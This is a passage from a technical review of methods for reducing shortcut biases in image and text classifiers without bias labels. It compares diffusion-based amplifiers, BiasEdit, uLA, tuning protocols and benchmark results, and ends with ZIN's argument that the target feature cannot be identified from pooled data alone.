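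They tested two ways of using the amplifier. One labels a real image as conflicting if the amplifier misclassifies it with a loss more than three standard deviations above the mean, then trains a classifier with group DRO, using the inferred groups. The other replaces LfF's biased network with the frozen amplifier and leaves the weighting formula unchanged.

| Method | Waterbirds, worst group | BAR | BFFHQ, conflicting | ImageNet-A |
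|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 62.6% | 51.9% | 60.1% | 30.3% |
| LfF | 78.0% | 63.0% | 63.0% | – |
| JTT | 83.8% | 68.5% | 62.2% | – |
| Amplifier with group DRO | 90.8% | 70.4% | 74.7% | 39.8% |
| Amplifier with LfF | 91.6% | 72.8% | 70.9% | 37.5% |

On Waterbirds, both versions matched the 91.4% that group DRO scored with true group labels. On CIFAR-10 without an added bias, they scored slightly higher than ordinary training, so the method seems safe to use when the developer doesn't know whether a bias exists.

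It is less clear how much of the gain comes from the synthetic images. The amplifier is a DenseNet-121 pretrained on ImageNet, and none of the ablations trains that network on the real images instead. Exaggerating the effect of the label raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds with group DRO from 87.9% at $w=0$ to 90.8% at $w=1$, but larger values of $w$ gave lower scores.

The evidence that the generator *amplifies* the bias is indirect. Two annotators checked the generated images for the bias, and automatically generated captions often mentioned water or land. The reported results of these checks do not include the share of conflicting images, so they do not show whether that share is lower than in the training data.

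Ciranni and colleagues report that the amplifier separates aligned from conflicting samples with 89% accuracy on Waterbirds and 96% on BFFHQ. If these are plain accuracies, they are lower than the 95% and 99.5% that calling every image aligned would score. BFFHQ has only 96 conflicting images among its 19,200 faces, and at 96% accuracy the amplifier misclassifies about 770 faces. This may explain why the loss threshold raised accuracy on BFFHQ from 71.4% to 74.7% but made almost no difference on Waterbirds.

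Training the diffusion model takes the most time. It took about 14 hours on the BFFHQ faces, even with the images shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. The model may also generate worse images if the training set is very small.

### BiasEdit: naming the bias and editing it

Reddy, Dash and colleagues (2022) point out in *Counterfactual Generation Under Confounding* that changing one attribute of an image becomes harder as attributes in the training data become more strongly correlated. If every waterbird has water behind it, the data do not show what a waterbird on land looks like. Their generator learns to change attributes separately, but it needs training images labelled with their attributes. Diffusing DeBias avoids the problem because it only needs images that follow the bias. *BiasEdit* avoids it by using two models already trained on other data: a *vision-language model*, which describes images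 in words, and an image editor that follows written instructions.

The vision-language model lists keywords for every training image, such as "male", "tie" and "glasses". For each class $c$, the method keeps the keywords $a$ that make the class more likely, then selects the one that carries the most information about it:

$$P(c\mid a)>P(c),\qquad a_{\text{bias}}^c=\arg\max_a\,\big[H(Z_c)-H(Z_c\mid W_a)\big]$$

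$Z_c$ indicates whether an image belongs to class $c$, and $W_a$ indicates whether its keywords include $a$. Suppose half of 1,000 faces are young, and the keyword "woman" appears for every young face and no others. This keyword gives one bit of information about the class. If "snow" appears only once, for a young face, it also makes "young" more likely but gives only about 0.001 bits.

Both conditions are necessary. On faces, the first condition alone selected rare words, such as "snacks" for the young and "brazil" for the old. The information condition alone selected "man" for both classes, because the word's absence is as informative about the young as its presence is about the old. Together, the conditions selected "woman" for the young and "man" for the old. On the same fully biased data, an earlier method that looks for keywords among misclassified images found "glasses" and "jugglings".

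The editor then makes two new images from each original. One edit changes only the bias, for example turning a young woman into a young man. The other changes only the class, turning the young woman into an old woman, and the new image is labeled "old". An ordinary classifier trains on the originals and both sets of edits.

The next table covers training sets with no conflicting images. Each cell gives accuracy on conflicting test images, then on aligned ones. The experimenters used validation images with the same bias as the training data to decide when to stop training.

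| Dataset | Ordinary training | LfF | SelecMix | BiasEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 0.6 / 100.0% | 1.1 / 100.0% | 2.2 / 99.9% | 91.3 / 96.6% |
| BFFHQ | 38.0 / 99.3% | 39.5 / 97.9% | 39.2 / 92.2% | 62.5 / 98.9% |
| Dogs and cats | 20.0 / 97.3% | 30.4 / 83.5% | 32.4 / 72.3% | 59.0 / 96.9% |
| Waterbirds | 21.7 / 95.1% | 39.9 / 83.5% | 54.7 / 84.2% | 58.3 / 91.5% |

BiasEdit almost solves the coloured-digits task, on which the other methods fail completely. On photographs, it also does much better than ordinary training, but its accuracy on conflicting images is only 8 to 13 points above chance.

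These scores are lower than one would expect from the make-up of the training data. With two classes, each original leads to two conflicting images, so if every edit worked, the shortcut would be wrong for two thirds of the training set. Yet the classifier does far better on aligned test images. Some edits probably fail. Another possible reason is that the unedited photographs all still follow the bias, so a network that can detect traces of editing could keep using the shortcut for real photographs.

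*BiasEdit* also tests each type of edit alone and compares editing with generating a new image from a changed caption. The table gives the mean of the accuracies on bias-aligned and bias-conflicting images.

| Images added to the biased set | Colored MNIST | BFFHQ | Dogs and cats | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 68.6% | 58.7% | 58.4% |
| New pictures from captions | 69.1% | 62.0% | 61.8% | 62.0% |
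| Edits of the bias | 94.4% | 78.9% | 73.4% | 66.9% |
| Edits of the class | 63.1% | 75.5% | 69.0% | 72.0% |
| Both types of edit | 94.0% | 80.7% | 78.0% | 74.9% |

Generating new images from captions helped much less than editing existing ones, and it made results worse on faces. The generated images often differ from the originals in pose and camera angle, which captions rarely describe, while edits keep most of the original image. Having three times as much data does not explain the benefit, since using a random selection the same size as the original set lowered results by at most 5 points.

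BiasEdit can also handle two biases at once. On a version of CelebA in which smiling correlates with both gender and age, it raised worst-group accuracy from 46.9% to 63.4%, compared with 53.8% for the best other method. In-distribution accuracy was almost unchanged.

### Does pretraining replace the bias labels?

When every young face is a woman and every old face is a man, the images and numbered class labels don't show whether the target is age or gender. BiasEdit solves this by using the *name* of the class. It removes the class keyword from the list of possible biases and tells the editor what to keep or change. The editor then uses what it learned from other data about young men and old women.

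The objection that pretraining has replaced bias labels is therefore largely correct for BiasEdit. The other methods in the comparison received neither class names nor a pretrained editor, so their failure on fully biased data is weak evidence of how well they use the data they have. *BiasEdit* reports better results on faces with newer vision-language and editing models, and presents this as an advantage.

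Using pretrained models instead of bias labels is often an advantage in practice, because labels require new work for every dataset, while the same models can serve many. But the approach works only for attributes that the models can name and edit. BiasEdit's keywords fit some of the digits' colours poorly, since subtle differences in colour are hard to put into words. A small metal token in a chest X-ray could be even harder to describe.

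Removing the class name also does not remove every description of the target. On coloured digits with 1% or 5% conflicting samples, "circle" was the third most informative keyword for the digit 0, below the colour "red". If "circle" had ranked first, the method would have treated the digit's shape as the bias and tried to edit it out.

Pretrained generators can add biases of their own. Ciranni and colleagues cite evidence that diffusion models produce stereotyped images, and their method depends on this. It is a risk for BiasEdit, however, because if the editor tends to add glasses when it makes a face older, glasses can become a new shortcut. BiasEdit keeps the original photographs in the training set partly to limit this risk.

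Another precaution is to filter the generated images. *Leveraging Text-to-Image Generation for Handling Spurious Correlation* (Yazdan Parast, Azam and Akhtar, 2025) combines the part of an image that defines its class with elements from other classes. It then discards unsuitable results, using an ordinary classifier's predictions and scores for which parts of the image influenced those predictions. The paper reports higher worst-group accuracy than earlier methods, but the filter relies on the biased classifier that the method is meant to correct.

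The strongest reply to the concern about new biases is that the gains appear on unedited test images. The gains are smaller on messier data. On web photographs of doctors and nurses, BiasEdit correctly identified gender as the bias and raised accuracy on conflicting images from 44.0% to 53.1%. Accuracy on aligned images fell by 4 points, so the mean of the two rose by only 2.5 points.

The experimenters also asked 22 people to rate 80 randomly chosen edits of these photographs on a five-point scale. The average scores were 4.1 for making the intended change, 4.3 for preserving the rest of the picture, and 4.3 for looking natural. These ratings suggest that most individual edits succeed, but people who judge one picture at a time are unlikely to notice an attribute that the editor adds more often to doctors than to nurses.

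## Where bias labels still enter: tuning, model selection and benchmarks

"Without bias labels" usually means without bias labels for the *training* samples. The developer still has to choose settings, decide when to stop training and measure the result, and most studies use bias labels for these steps. Checking whether an image editor has added a new shortcut raises the same problem, because the developer needs pictures on which that shortcut fails, and somebody has to think of the shortcut before anyone can collect them.

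### Tuning for the average or for the worst group

Liu and colleagues measured how much group labels in the validation set contribute to worst-group accuracy. They tuned three methods twice, once for average validation accuracy, which requires only class labels, and once for worst-group validation accuracy, which requires group labels. The table gives worst-group accuracy on the test set.

| Method | Waterbirds, tuned for average | Waterbirds, tuned for worst group | CelebA, tuned for average | CelebA, tuned for worst group |
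|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR DRO | 62.0% | 75.9% | 36.1% | 64.4% |
| LfF | 44.1% | 78.0% | 24.4% | 77.2% |
| JTT | 62.5% | 86.7% | 40.6% | 81.1% |

Without group labels, all three methods do worse than ERM, which scored 72.6% on Waterbirds and 47.2% on CelebA. (Liu and colleagues had tuned ERM for its worst group, which favours it in this comparison.)

CelebA shows why average accuracy is a poor guide. Blond men make up 0.9% of the images, so raising accuracy on them from 47% to 81%, as JTT does, adds only 0.3 points to the average. JTT also loses accuracy on other groups, which leaves its average 7.6 points below ERM's. Tuning for the average therefore rules out the settings that make JTT work. Liu and colleagues found that it typically led to longer training and a weaker penalty on the network's weights, which both make the exceptions easier to memorise.

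Group labels for a validation set cost less than labels for the training set, and a small validation set may be enough. On CelebA, JTT's worst-group accuracy stayed at 81.1% with a fifth or a tenth of the validation set, and was 82.2% with a twentieth, or 993 images. On Waterbirds, it was 84.0% with a fifth, 86.9% with a tenth (119 images) and 76.0% with a twentieth. (The published caption attributes this last drop to CelebA, but the figures show it on Waterbirds.)

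Five percent of the Waterbirds validation set is about 60 images, of which about seven show a waterbird on land, so one image changes that group's accuracy by about 14 points. But tuning on the smallest CelebA set worked even though it contains about nine blond men, so these results don't establish a safe minimum.

Labelling a hundred images is cheap, but, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, the developer must already know the bias to define the groups.

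### Selecting a model without group labels

Tsirigotis, Monteiro and colleagues (2023), in *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information*, remove group labels from validation as well. Their method, uLA (unsupervised logit adjustment), replaces them with the predictions of a biased network:

1. Train an image encoder by *self-supervised learning*, which needs no class labels. The encoder learns, for example, to match two altered copies of the same image. For Waterbirds, Tsirigotis and colleagues instead took an encoder pretrained on ImageNet.
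2. Freeze the encoder and train a linear classifier on its features to predict the class. Its prediction $\hat y_b$ serves as a pseudo-bias label. A linear classifier on fixed features cannot easily memorise exceptions, so it tends to keep making the shortcut's mistakes.
3. Train the final classifier, starting from the same encoder, with adjusted outputs:

$$p_\theta(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\exp\!\big(h_\theta(x)_y+\eta\,\log\hat p(y\mid\hat y_b(x))\big)$$

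Here $h_\theta(x)_y$ is the network's output for class $y$, and $\hat p(y\mid\hat y_b)$ is the estimated share of class $y$ among the training samples for which the biased network predicts $\hat y_b$. The constant $\eta$ sets the strength of the adjustment.

Suppose that 99% of the images the biased network classifies as "3" are 3s and 0.1% are 7s. With $\eta=1$, the adjustment adds −0.01 to the output for "3" and −6.9 to the output for "7". During training, the network gets a red 7 right only if its own output for "7" exceeds its output for "3" by at least 6.9, so it needs evidence from the shape. The adjustment is not applied at test time. This method is close to a product of experts, except that the added term depends only on the class the biased network predicts, not on its confidence about each image.

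Tsirigotis and colleagues prove that this training maximises a lower bound on unbiased accuracy if it uses true bias labels and the adjusted model can represent the true class probabilities. The proof does not cover pseudo-labels.

To choose settings and a stopping point, they compute

$$\widehat A=\frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{y}\sum_{\hat y_b}A_{y,\hat y_b}$$

where $A_{y,\hat y_b}$ is the accuracy on validation samples with label $y$ and biased prediction $\hat y_b$. This is unbiased accuracy with the biased network's answers in place of the bias attribute. On Waterbirds, for instance, waterbirds that the biased network calls landbirds stand in for waterbirds on land. With few classes, Tsirigotis and colleagues found it better to use the lowest of the $K^2$ accuracies instead of the mean.

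The next table shows the worst-group accuracies the papers report. *MaskTune* hides parts of the images in a second round of training. *Logit correction* resembles uLA but trains its biased network alongside the main one.

| Method | Group labels for tuning | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, figures from Liu and colleagues | listed as none | 72.6% | 47.2% |
| ERM, figures from another team | yes | 86.7% | 77.8% |
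| MaskTune | none | 86.4% | 78.0% |
| uLA | none | 86.1% | 86.5% |
| JTT | yes | 86.0% | 81.1% |
| Logit correction | yes | 90.5% | 88.1% |
| Group DRO | yes, and in training | 91.4% | 88.9% |

On CelebA, uLA does much better than MaskTune and comes within three points of group DRO, although its score varied by 3.7 points between runs. On Waterbirds it matches MaskTune and JTT.

The two ERM rows show why comparisons with a baseline need caution. Liu and colleagues tuned their ERM network for its worst group, so both rows used group labels, yet they differ by 14 points on Waterbirds and 31 on CelebA. The better ERM network does as well as JTT on Waterbirds.

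The selection rule works only if the biased network keeps making the mistakes that come from relying on the shortcut. If the network fits every training label, the rule comes close to measuring in-distribution accuracy. Across many settings on Corrupted CIFAR-10, the rule's score correlated with unbiased test accuracy at 0.82 when the biased network used self-supervised features and at 0.69 when it trained on class labels throughout, though the confidence intervals overlap.

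Group labels cannot help with tuning if some combinations of class and bias are missing from both the training and validation data. Tsirigotis and colleagues tested this case by classifying the shape of objects in six colours, photographed in the grip of a robot arm. When each shape appeared in only three colours during training, half of the test combinations were new. ERM scored 47.7%, JTT 48.9% and group DRO 46.0%, so they classified almost none of the new combinations correctly. uLA scored 80.5%, but according to their ablation this gain came from self-supervised pretraining, since the pseudo-labels were far less useful here than true bias labels.

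### Unstated tuning and strong biases

Researchers also learn about the bias from the standard datasets. Each dataset usually has one known bias, which agrees with the label in at least 95% of the training samples. Its makers usually also used bias labels to build the test set. Researchers who design a method for these datasets can assume that a strong bias is present and easy to learn.

In *Improving Evaluation of Debiasing in Image Classification*, Lee and colleagues found that the original papers on ReBias, LfF and feature swapping did not state how they chose their settings and stopping points. They propose tuning with the *Align-Conflict score*, the harmonic mean of the accuracies on aligned and conflicting validation samples:

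$$\text{AC}=\frac{2\,A_{\text{aligned}}\,A_{\text{conflicting}}}{A_{\text{aligned}}+A_{\text{conflicting}}}$$

If 1% of validation samples conflict with the bias, a network that correctly classifies 98% of aligned samples and 50% of conflicting ones has an average accuracy of 97.5%. Its AC score, the harmonic mean of its accuracies on aligned and conflicting samples, is only 66.2%. The score can be used with a randomly drawn validation set, but someone has to label which samples conflict with the bias.

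Tuning with this score instead of average accuracy raised bias-conflicting accuracy from 33.3% to 52.1% on Waterbirds with 0.5% bias-conflicting samples, averaged over ordinary training and eight de-biasing methods. It made almost no difference on BFFHQ with the same share of conflicting samples.

Choosing the size of LfF's biased network also normally requires bias labels. On BFFHQ with 1% bias-conflicting samples, replacing the ResNet-18 used as the biased network with a three-layer network raised LfF's unbiased accuracy from 73.4% to 80.5%.

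Lee and colleagues then compared the methods on strongly and weakly biased data, with the same architecture for each dataset. The table gives unbiased accuracy for ordinary training and four of the methods.

| Dataset and conflicting share | Ordinary training | ReBias | LfF | Feature swapping | BiasEnsemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, 0.5% | 34.6% | 21.6% | 62.0% | 60.0% | 66.7% |
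| Colored MNIST, 20% | 92.8% | 91.7% | 90.8% | 92.0% | 91.3% |
| BFFHQ, 0.5% | 73.5% | 76.6% | 73.1% | 71.7% | 69.6% |
| BFFHQ, 20% | 95.5% | 96.4% | 83.6% | 91.0% | 89.6% |
| Waterbirds, 0.5% | 64.2% | 66.6% | 59.8% | 66.6% | 61.7% |
| Waterbirds, 20% | 79.2% | 79.3% | 72.9% | 77.2% | 78.0% |
| BAR, 1% | 81.4% | 81.9% | 82.1% | 82.8% | 82.5% |
| BAR, 20% | 95.1% | 93.6% | 95.6% | 95.6% | 95.1% |

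With 20% conflicting samples, the three methods that need no knowledge of the bias do worse than ordinary training on every dataset except BAR, where the differences are tiny. These datasets are still biased. On Waterbirds, for example, ordinary training is 20 points less accurate on conflicting images than on aligned ones.

No method is best in every setting. ReBias reached 70.5% on strongly biased coloured digits with its own convolutional architecture, but with the three-layer network used here it scores 21.6%, below ordinary training. On faces, it beats ordinary training at every bias level. A method with low unbiased accuracy may also still do better on images that conflict with the bias. On the most biased version of Waterbirds, LfF is 4 points below ordinary training overall but 19 points above it on these images.

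### Weak, rare and absent biases

Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Debiasing*, ask whether such strong biases are typical of real data. They describe a dataset by two quantities. The *magnitude* of a bias value $a$ measures how far it shifts the distribution of labels, using the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how different two distributions are. The *prevalence* is the share of samples that have a bias value with a magnitude above some threshold $\theta$:

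$$\rho_a=\text{KL}\big(P(Y)\,\Vert\,P(Y\mid B=a)\big),\qquad \text{prevalence}=\sum_{a:\,\rho_a>\theta}P(B=a)$$

With two equally common classes, a bias value that accompanies its class 95% of the time has a magnitude of 0.83. At 71%, the magnitude is about 0.1.

At this lower threshold, the prevalence is 1 in the standard benchmarks, because every digit has a colour and nearly every colour predicts a digit. It is 0.08 in COCO, a large collection of web photographs, and 0.15 in COMPAS, records from an algorithm that estimates whether convicted criminals will reoffend. In COCO, a skateboard is a good clue that the person is a man, but few photographs contain one. The remaining samples are *bias-neutral*, meaning they neither align nor conflict with the bias.

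Kuang and colleagues built versions of two standard datasets to match these cases. The table gives average accuracy on a balanced test set. "With DiD" means with *Debias in Destruction*, the repair they propose.

| Bias in the training data | Ordinary training | LfF | LfF with DiD | Feature swapping | Feature swapping with DiD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, strong and common | 53.4% | 64.6% | 68.0% | 67.4% | 70.5% |
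| Digits, strong but rare | 89.8% | 63.3% | 89.1% | 72.2% | 89.0% |
| Digits, weak and rare | 91.7% | 69.7% | 91.1% | 74.9% | 91.4% |
| Digits, none | 94.1% | 70.2% | 93.2% | 75.2% | 92.2% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, strong and common | 35.4% | 39.0% | 41.5% | 39.5% | 42.8% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, strong but rare | 65.1% | 54.1% | 63.0% | 54.5% | 61.6% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, weak and rare | 64.3% | 55.4% | 62.7% | 56.1% | 62.0% |
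| Corrupted CIFAR-10, none | 67.9% | 52.0% | 57.3% | 58.5% | 64.6% |

De-biasing helps only when the bias is strong and common. Without any bias, LfF lowers accuracy by 24 points on the digits and 16 on Corrupted CIFAR-10. With a strong but rare bias, it lowers accuracy even on the digits that conflict with the bias, from 85.2% to 58.0%.

The bias-neutral samples cause this. The biased network has no shortcut for them, so it learns their target attribute and classifies them correctly, with low loss. LfF treats low loss as a sign of bias and gives these samples little weight, although they are the best source of information about the target.

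DiD destroys the target attribute in the biased network's input by shuffling image patches, which removes shape, or by shuffling the words of a text. This recovers most of the lost accuracy on the digits, but ordinary training remains the best choice in all six rows without a strong, common bias. DiD also requires the developer to know that the target depends on shape, much as ReBias requires them to know that the bias does not depend on shape.

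The size of the damage is uncertain. Lee and colleagues found that LfF scored only two points below ordinary training on digits with 20% conflicting samples, but they had used bias labels to tune it for that dataset.

### Twelve methods under one protocol

Scores from different papers are hard to compare because each team chooses its own networks and settings. Sarridis, Koutlis and colleagues, in *VB-Mitigator*, put twelve methods into one software library and ran each with five random seeds. The table gives worst-group accuracy for seven of these methods on a version of CelebA with 90% alignment, on Waterbirds, and on UrbanCars, which has two biases.

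| Method | Bias labels in training | CelebA | Waterbirds | UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | yes | 48.9% | 66.4% | 20.0% |
| Domain-independent training | yes | 84.9% | 91.6% | 86.1% |
| BAdd | yes | 89.0% | 94.0% | 84.6% |
| LfF | no | 58.6% | 94.4% | 46.9% |
| JTT | no | 74.7% | 90.9% | 72.5% |
| Spectral decoupling | no | 52.1% | 94.1% | 58.6% |
| MAVias | no | 84.9% | 95.9% | 80.8% |

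*Domain-independent training* gives each bias value its own output layer. *BAdd* takes features that describe the bias and adds them to the main network's features during training, so the network does not need to learn them. *MAVias* uses pretrained models to tag everything visible in an image and penalises reliance on tags that are irrelevant to the class.

The protocol was uneven across methods. Sarridis and colleagues mostly took each method's settings from its original paper, but they set the strength of FLAC and MAVias, two of their own methods, separately for each dataset. They also ran Group DRO without the strong penalty on large weights that it needs, which probably explains why it scored 25 points below its usual result on Waterbirds.

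The results also don't include ordinary training. On Waterbirds, LfF, spectral decoupling and two other methods all scored between 94.1% and 94.7%, and the same four did poorly on CelebA. These methods may have changed little about the network, in which case ordinary training would have scored about the same.

Few rankings stay the same across these comparisons. LfF consistently beats ordinary training on strongly biased coloured digits. JTT beats ordinary training on CelebA and CivilComments in tests by Liu and colleagues and by Kuang and colleagues. On MultiNLI, Liu and colleagues found that JTT's worst-group accuracy was 4.7 points higher than ordinary training's, while Kuang and colleagues found it was 3.4 points lower.

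JTT beats LfF on CelebA's hair-colour task in both sets of tests that compare them, but the order reverses on Waterbirds. Feature swapping originally beat LfF on coloured digits, but it trails by 2 to 6 points in Lee and colleagues' tests with up to 5% conflicting samples. Group DRO is an upper bound only when it is carefully tuned.

### Several biases at once

In UrbanCars, the background and a second object each indicate the type of car in 95% of images. If exceptions occur independently, only 0.25% of images conflict with both biases, so the hardest groups are much rarer than in a dataset with one bias. A network can also switch from one shortcut to the other. An image with an unusual background may still contain the usual object, so a biased network can classify it correctly, and error-based methods will then miss it.

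On UrbanCars, Sarridis and colleagues found that even several methods that use bias labels did poorly, which they attribute to these methods' focus on one attribute. *Bias Balance*, for example, scored 93.2% on Waterbirds but 66.2% on UrbanCars. These scores too depend heavily on the set-up. Sarridis and colleagues reported 72.5% for JTT on UrbanCars, while Hu and colleagues reported 33.3%.

Dwivedi, Kumar and Kurmi, in *Multi-Attribute Bias Mitigation via Representation Learning*, propose a method for reducing several known biases. It first trains one encoder per bias and adds these encoders' features to the main network's. It then removes the encoders and fine-tunes the main network, penalizing changes along the directions that describe the biases.

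They tested it on digits in which both the digit's colour and the background colour follow the label. The table gives unbiased accuracy.

| Method | 90% alignment | 95% alignment | 99% alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 82.5% | 57.9% | 25.5% |
| EnD | 82.5% | 57.5% | 25.7% |
| FLAC | 84.4% | 63.1% | 32.4% |
| BAdd | 95.6% | 89.0% | 69.5% |
| The proposed method | 96.1% | 91.5% | 74.6% |

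EnD, which separates samples that share a bias label, brings no benefit here. BAdd handles both biases fairly well and already provides most of the improvement. On COCO photographs, where the task is to recognise gender, the new method scores higher than BAdd on people with unexpected sports objects (83.9% vs. 77.8%) but slightly lower on people with unexpected kitchen objects (82.4% vs. 83.1%).

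The method needs a training label for every bias, and the comparison does not include LfF or JTT. The results therefore provide little evidence about data with several unidentified biases.

ImageNet-9 is a set of photographs in nine broad classes, and nobody has listed all of its biases. Sarridis and colleagues measured accuracy with the objects placed on random backgrounds. MAVias scored 89.6%, spectral decoupling 88.9%, JTT 86.2% and LfF 81.5%. The test still measures only one bias that researchers suspected, reliance on backgrounds.

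### Finding and naming the bias by machine

If a developer does not know the bias, software may be able to propose it. *BiasEdit* does this for images with keywords from a vision-language model. *UNMASK*, by Ravuru and Srivastava, does it for text and then tests whether the classifier really uses each proposed pattern:

1. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any text. A second language model checks the code.
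2. A statistical test looks for patterns associated with a class in one part of the data and keeps those that pass again in another part.
3. For each remaining pattern, the method looks at examples that contain it but belong to a different class. If the classifier relies on the pattern, it should wrongly predict the associated class more often on these examples than when the pattern is absent.
4. A language model then edits examples to remove the pattern without changing the meaning. The pattern counts as a shortcut if the edit significantly lowers the classifier's probability for the associated class.

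The last two steps test the classifier itself. In MultiNLI, the odds of "contradiction" are 2.86 times as high for sentence pairs with the word "never" as for the rest, but a particular network may ignore the word. Ravuru and Srivastava tested ten candidate patterns and confirmed nine for BERT and six for RoBERTa. RoBERTa did not use the patterns associated with contradiction. The patterns they found included the familiar shared-word and negation biases. On film reviews labelled as positive or negative, they confirmed no shortcuts, and de-biasing against the unconfirmed patterns did not help.

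The edits are a stronger check than correlation, but when an example contains several confirmed patterns, the language model removes them together, so part of the effect measured for one pattern may come from another. The method can also find only biases that can be stated as a short rule about the text.

*Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (Vitry, Edgeworth et al., 2026) looks for the bias inside a trained image classifier. The method needs a separate *audit set* with class labels but no bias labels. For each class, it cuts patches from images that the classifier assigns to that class and decomposes the network's features into a small number of non-negative "concepts", such as sea and feathers.

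They then take the misclassified images and adjust the features $a$ by one gradient step that lowers the loss, leaving the network itself unchanged:

$$a'=a-d\,\nabla_a L$$

A waterbird that the classifier calls a landbird already has the features of a waterbird. If the step adds "sea" to correct the mistake, the classifier probably relies on sea. Conversely, for a landbird that it calls a waterbird, the step should remove "sea". The score of concept $k$ averages the two effects:

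$$S_k=\tfrac12\big(E_k^{\text{FN}}+E_k^{\text{FP}}\big)$$

$E_k^{\text{FN}}$ is the net share of false negatives (images of the class that the classifier missed) in which the step switches the concept on. $E_k^{\text{FP}}$ is the net share of false positives (images wrongly assigned to the class) in which the step switches the concept off.

Vitry and colleagues checked the concepts against the known biases. On Waterbirds, concepts with a score above 0.55 consisted mostly of background, and their mean correlation with the true background label was 0.39, compared with 0.15 for other concepts. On CelebA, the corresponding correlations with gender were only 0.16 and 0.12. Suppressing the highest-scoring concepts still raised worst-group accuracy without retraining, by up to 10.4 points on CelebA and 17.9 on Waterbirds. The CelebA classifier may therefore rely on cues that only partly overlap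 with gender.

Vitry and colleagues also used known biases to set up the method. They chose the patch size and the number of concepts after measuring how well the concepts matched the known backgrounds and colours, and they derived the 0.55 threshold from the same datasets. On coloured digits, they report that no concept in an unbiased network scored above 0.7, so concepts scoring between 0.55 and 0.7 could be false alarms.

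### What each method needs to know

The table lists the information the main methods used in the published experiments. None of the trained classifiers needs a bias label to make a prediction. The last column refers to measuring whether the de-biasing worked.

| Method | Training | Tuning | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | bias label of every sample | group labels | group labels |
| Conditional HSIC | bias label of every sample | unbiased validation set | unbiased test set |
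| ReBias | type of bias | not stated | known colours, texture clusters or clips without scenery |
| Product of experts with a known bias | which features carry the bias | test sets, for the Learned-Mixin +H variant | data that break the known bias |
| CVaR DRO and JTT | class labels | group labels | group labels |
| LfF | class labels | not stated originally; group labels in later comparisons | balanced test set or group labels |
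| DeNetDM | class labels | small validation set with bias labels | aligned and conflicting test samples |
| DFR | group labels for a held-out set | group labels | group labels |
| ShortcutProbe | class labels, including half of the validation set | class labels | group labels |
| Feature swapping | class labels | not stated; some settings depend on the share of conflicting samples | unbiased or conflicting test samples |
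| SelecMix | class labels | best test accuracy during training | unbiased or conflicting test samples |
| BiasEdit | class names and pretrained models | validation set with the training bias | aligned and conflicting test samples |
| uLA | class labels and a pretrained encoder | class labels and a biased network's predictions | unbiased test set or group labels |

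## What theory says about learning without bias labels

uLA uses no bias labels for training or tuning, but it works only if its biased network makes the shortcut's mistakes. A better algorithm might seem able to drop this condition and work out from images and class labels alone which attribute is the bias. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, prove that no algorithm can do this in general, however much data it receives.

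### One dataset, two explanations

In one example, a label and two features each take the value 0 or 1. For coloured digits, the features could be shape and colour. Shape agrees with the label in 75% of samples and colour in 85%.

Two processes can produce these data. Each pools equal amounts of data from two *environments*, which are sources, such as hospitals or cameras, whose data differ. In the first process, shape is the target. The label follows the shape 75% of the time in both environments, and the colour then follows the label 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. In the second process, colour is the target. The label follows the colour 85% of the time in both environments, and the shape then follows the label 80% of the time in one and 70% in the other.

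| Features that agree with the label | Shape is target, environments 1 and 2 | Colour is target, environments 1 and 2 | Pooled data, both processes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 60% and 67.5% | 68% and 59.5% | 63.75% |
| Shape only | 15% and 7.5% | 12% and 10.5% | 11.25% |
| Colour only | 20% and 22.5% | 17% and 25.5% | 21.25% |
| Neither | 5% and 2.5% | 3% and 4.5% | 3.75% |

Suppose that at test time the bias agrees with the label only 10% of the time. If shape is the target, a classifier that follows shape scores 75% and one that follows colour scores 10%. If colour is the target, the shape classifier scores 10% and the colour classifier scores 85%. A classifier that picks randomly between shape and colour whenever they disagree does worse than guessing in both cases, scoring 42.5% if shape is the target and 47.5% if colour is. An algorithm that receives only the pooled data cannot determine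 which feature is the target.

### Testing the example on images

Environment labels can settle the question. *Invariant risk minimisation* (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, looks for features on which a single classifier is optimal in every environment. In the first process, a classifier that sees only colour should be 80% confident in one environment and 90% confident in the other, so no single classifier is best in both. One that sees only shape should be 75% confident in both. In practice, IRM adds a penalty to the training loss:

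$$\sum_e R^e(f)+\lambda\sum_e\Big\lVert\nabla_w R^e(w f)\big|_{w=1}\Big\rVert^2$$

$R^e$ is the average loss in environment $e$, and $w$ multiplies the network's output. If a slightly larger or smaller $w$ would lower the loss in some environment, the network's predictions are underconfident or overconfident there, and the penalty is positive.

*Environment inference for invariant learning* (EIIL), by Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel, does not need environment labels. It first trains an ordinary network as a reference. It then divides the training samples into two groups so that the reference network violates the IRM condition as strongly as possible. Roughly, one group contains the samples the reference network gets right, and the other contains its mistakes. Finally, it applies invariant learning to these groups.

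Lin and colleagues built image datasets from both processes. CMNIST is the two-class digit data that *Gradient Starvation* also used, with shape as the target. MCOLOR swaps the roles of shape and colour, so colour is the target. The table gives test accuracy. The last column estimates $q$, the share of cases in which each classifier follows shape when shape and colour disagree. A classifier that gives the shared answer when they agree should score $0.10+0.65q$ on CMNIST and $0.85-0.75q$ on MCOLOR.

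| Method | CMNIST | MCOLOR | Estimated $q$ from the two scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 14.5% | 80.1% | 7% and 7% |
| LfF | 21.2% | 74.2% | 17% and 14% |
| EIIL | 67.2% | 17.8% | 88% and 90% |
| IRM with known environments | 66.4% | 84.7% | 87% and 0% |

As expected from the example, the three methods without environment labels learn nearly the same classifier from both datasets, and only IRM, which uses environment labels, changes its choice of feature. EIIL's reference network learns colour, so the two groups differ in how colour relates to the label. EIIL therefore keeps shape, which is correct on CMNIST and wrong on MCOLOR.

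LfF's failure on CMNIST needs another explanation, because the bias there is colour, which is easier to learn than shape. Wrong labels may explain it, since a quarter of the labels contradict the shape, and Ahn and Yun found that wrong labels can make LfF perform worse than ordinary training.

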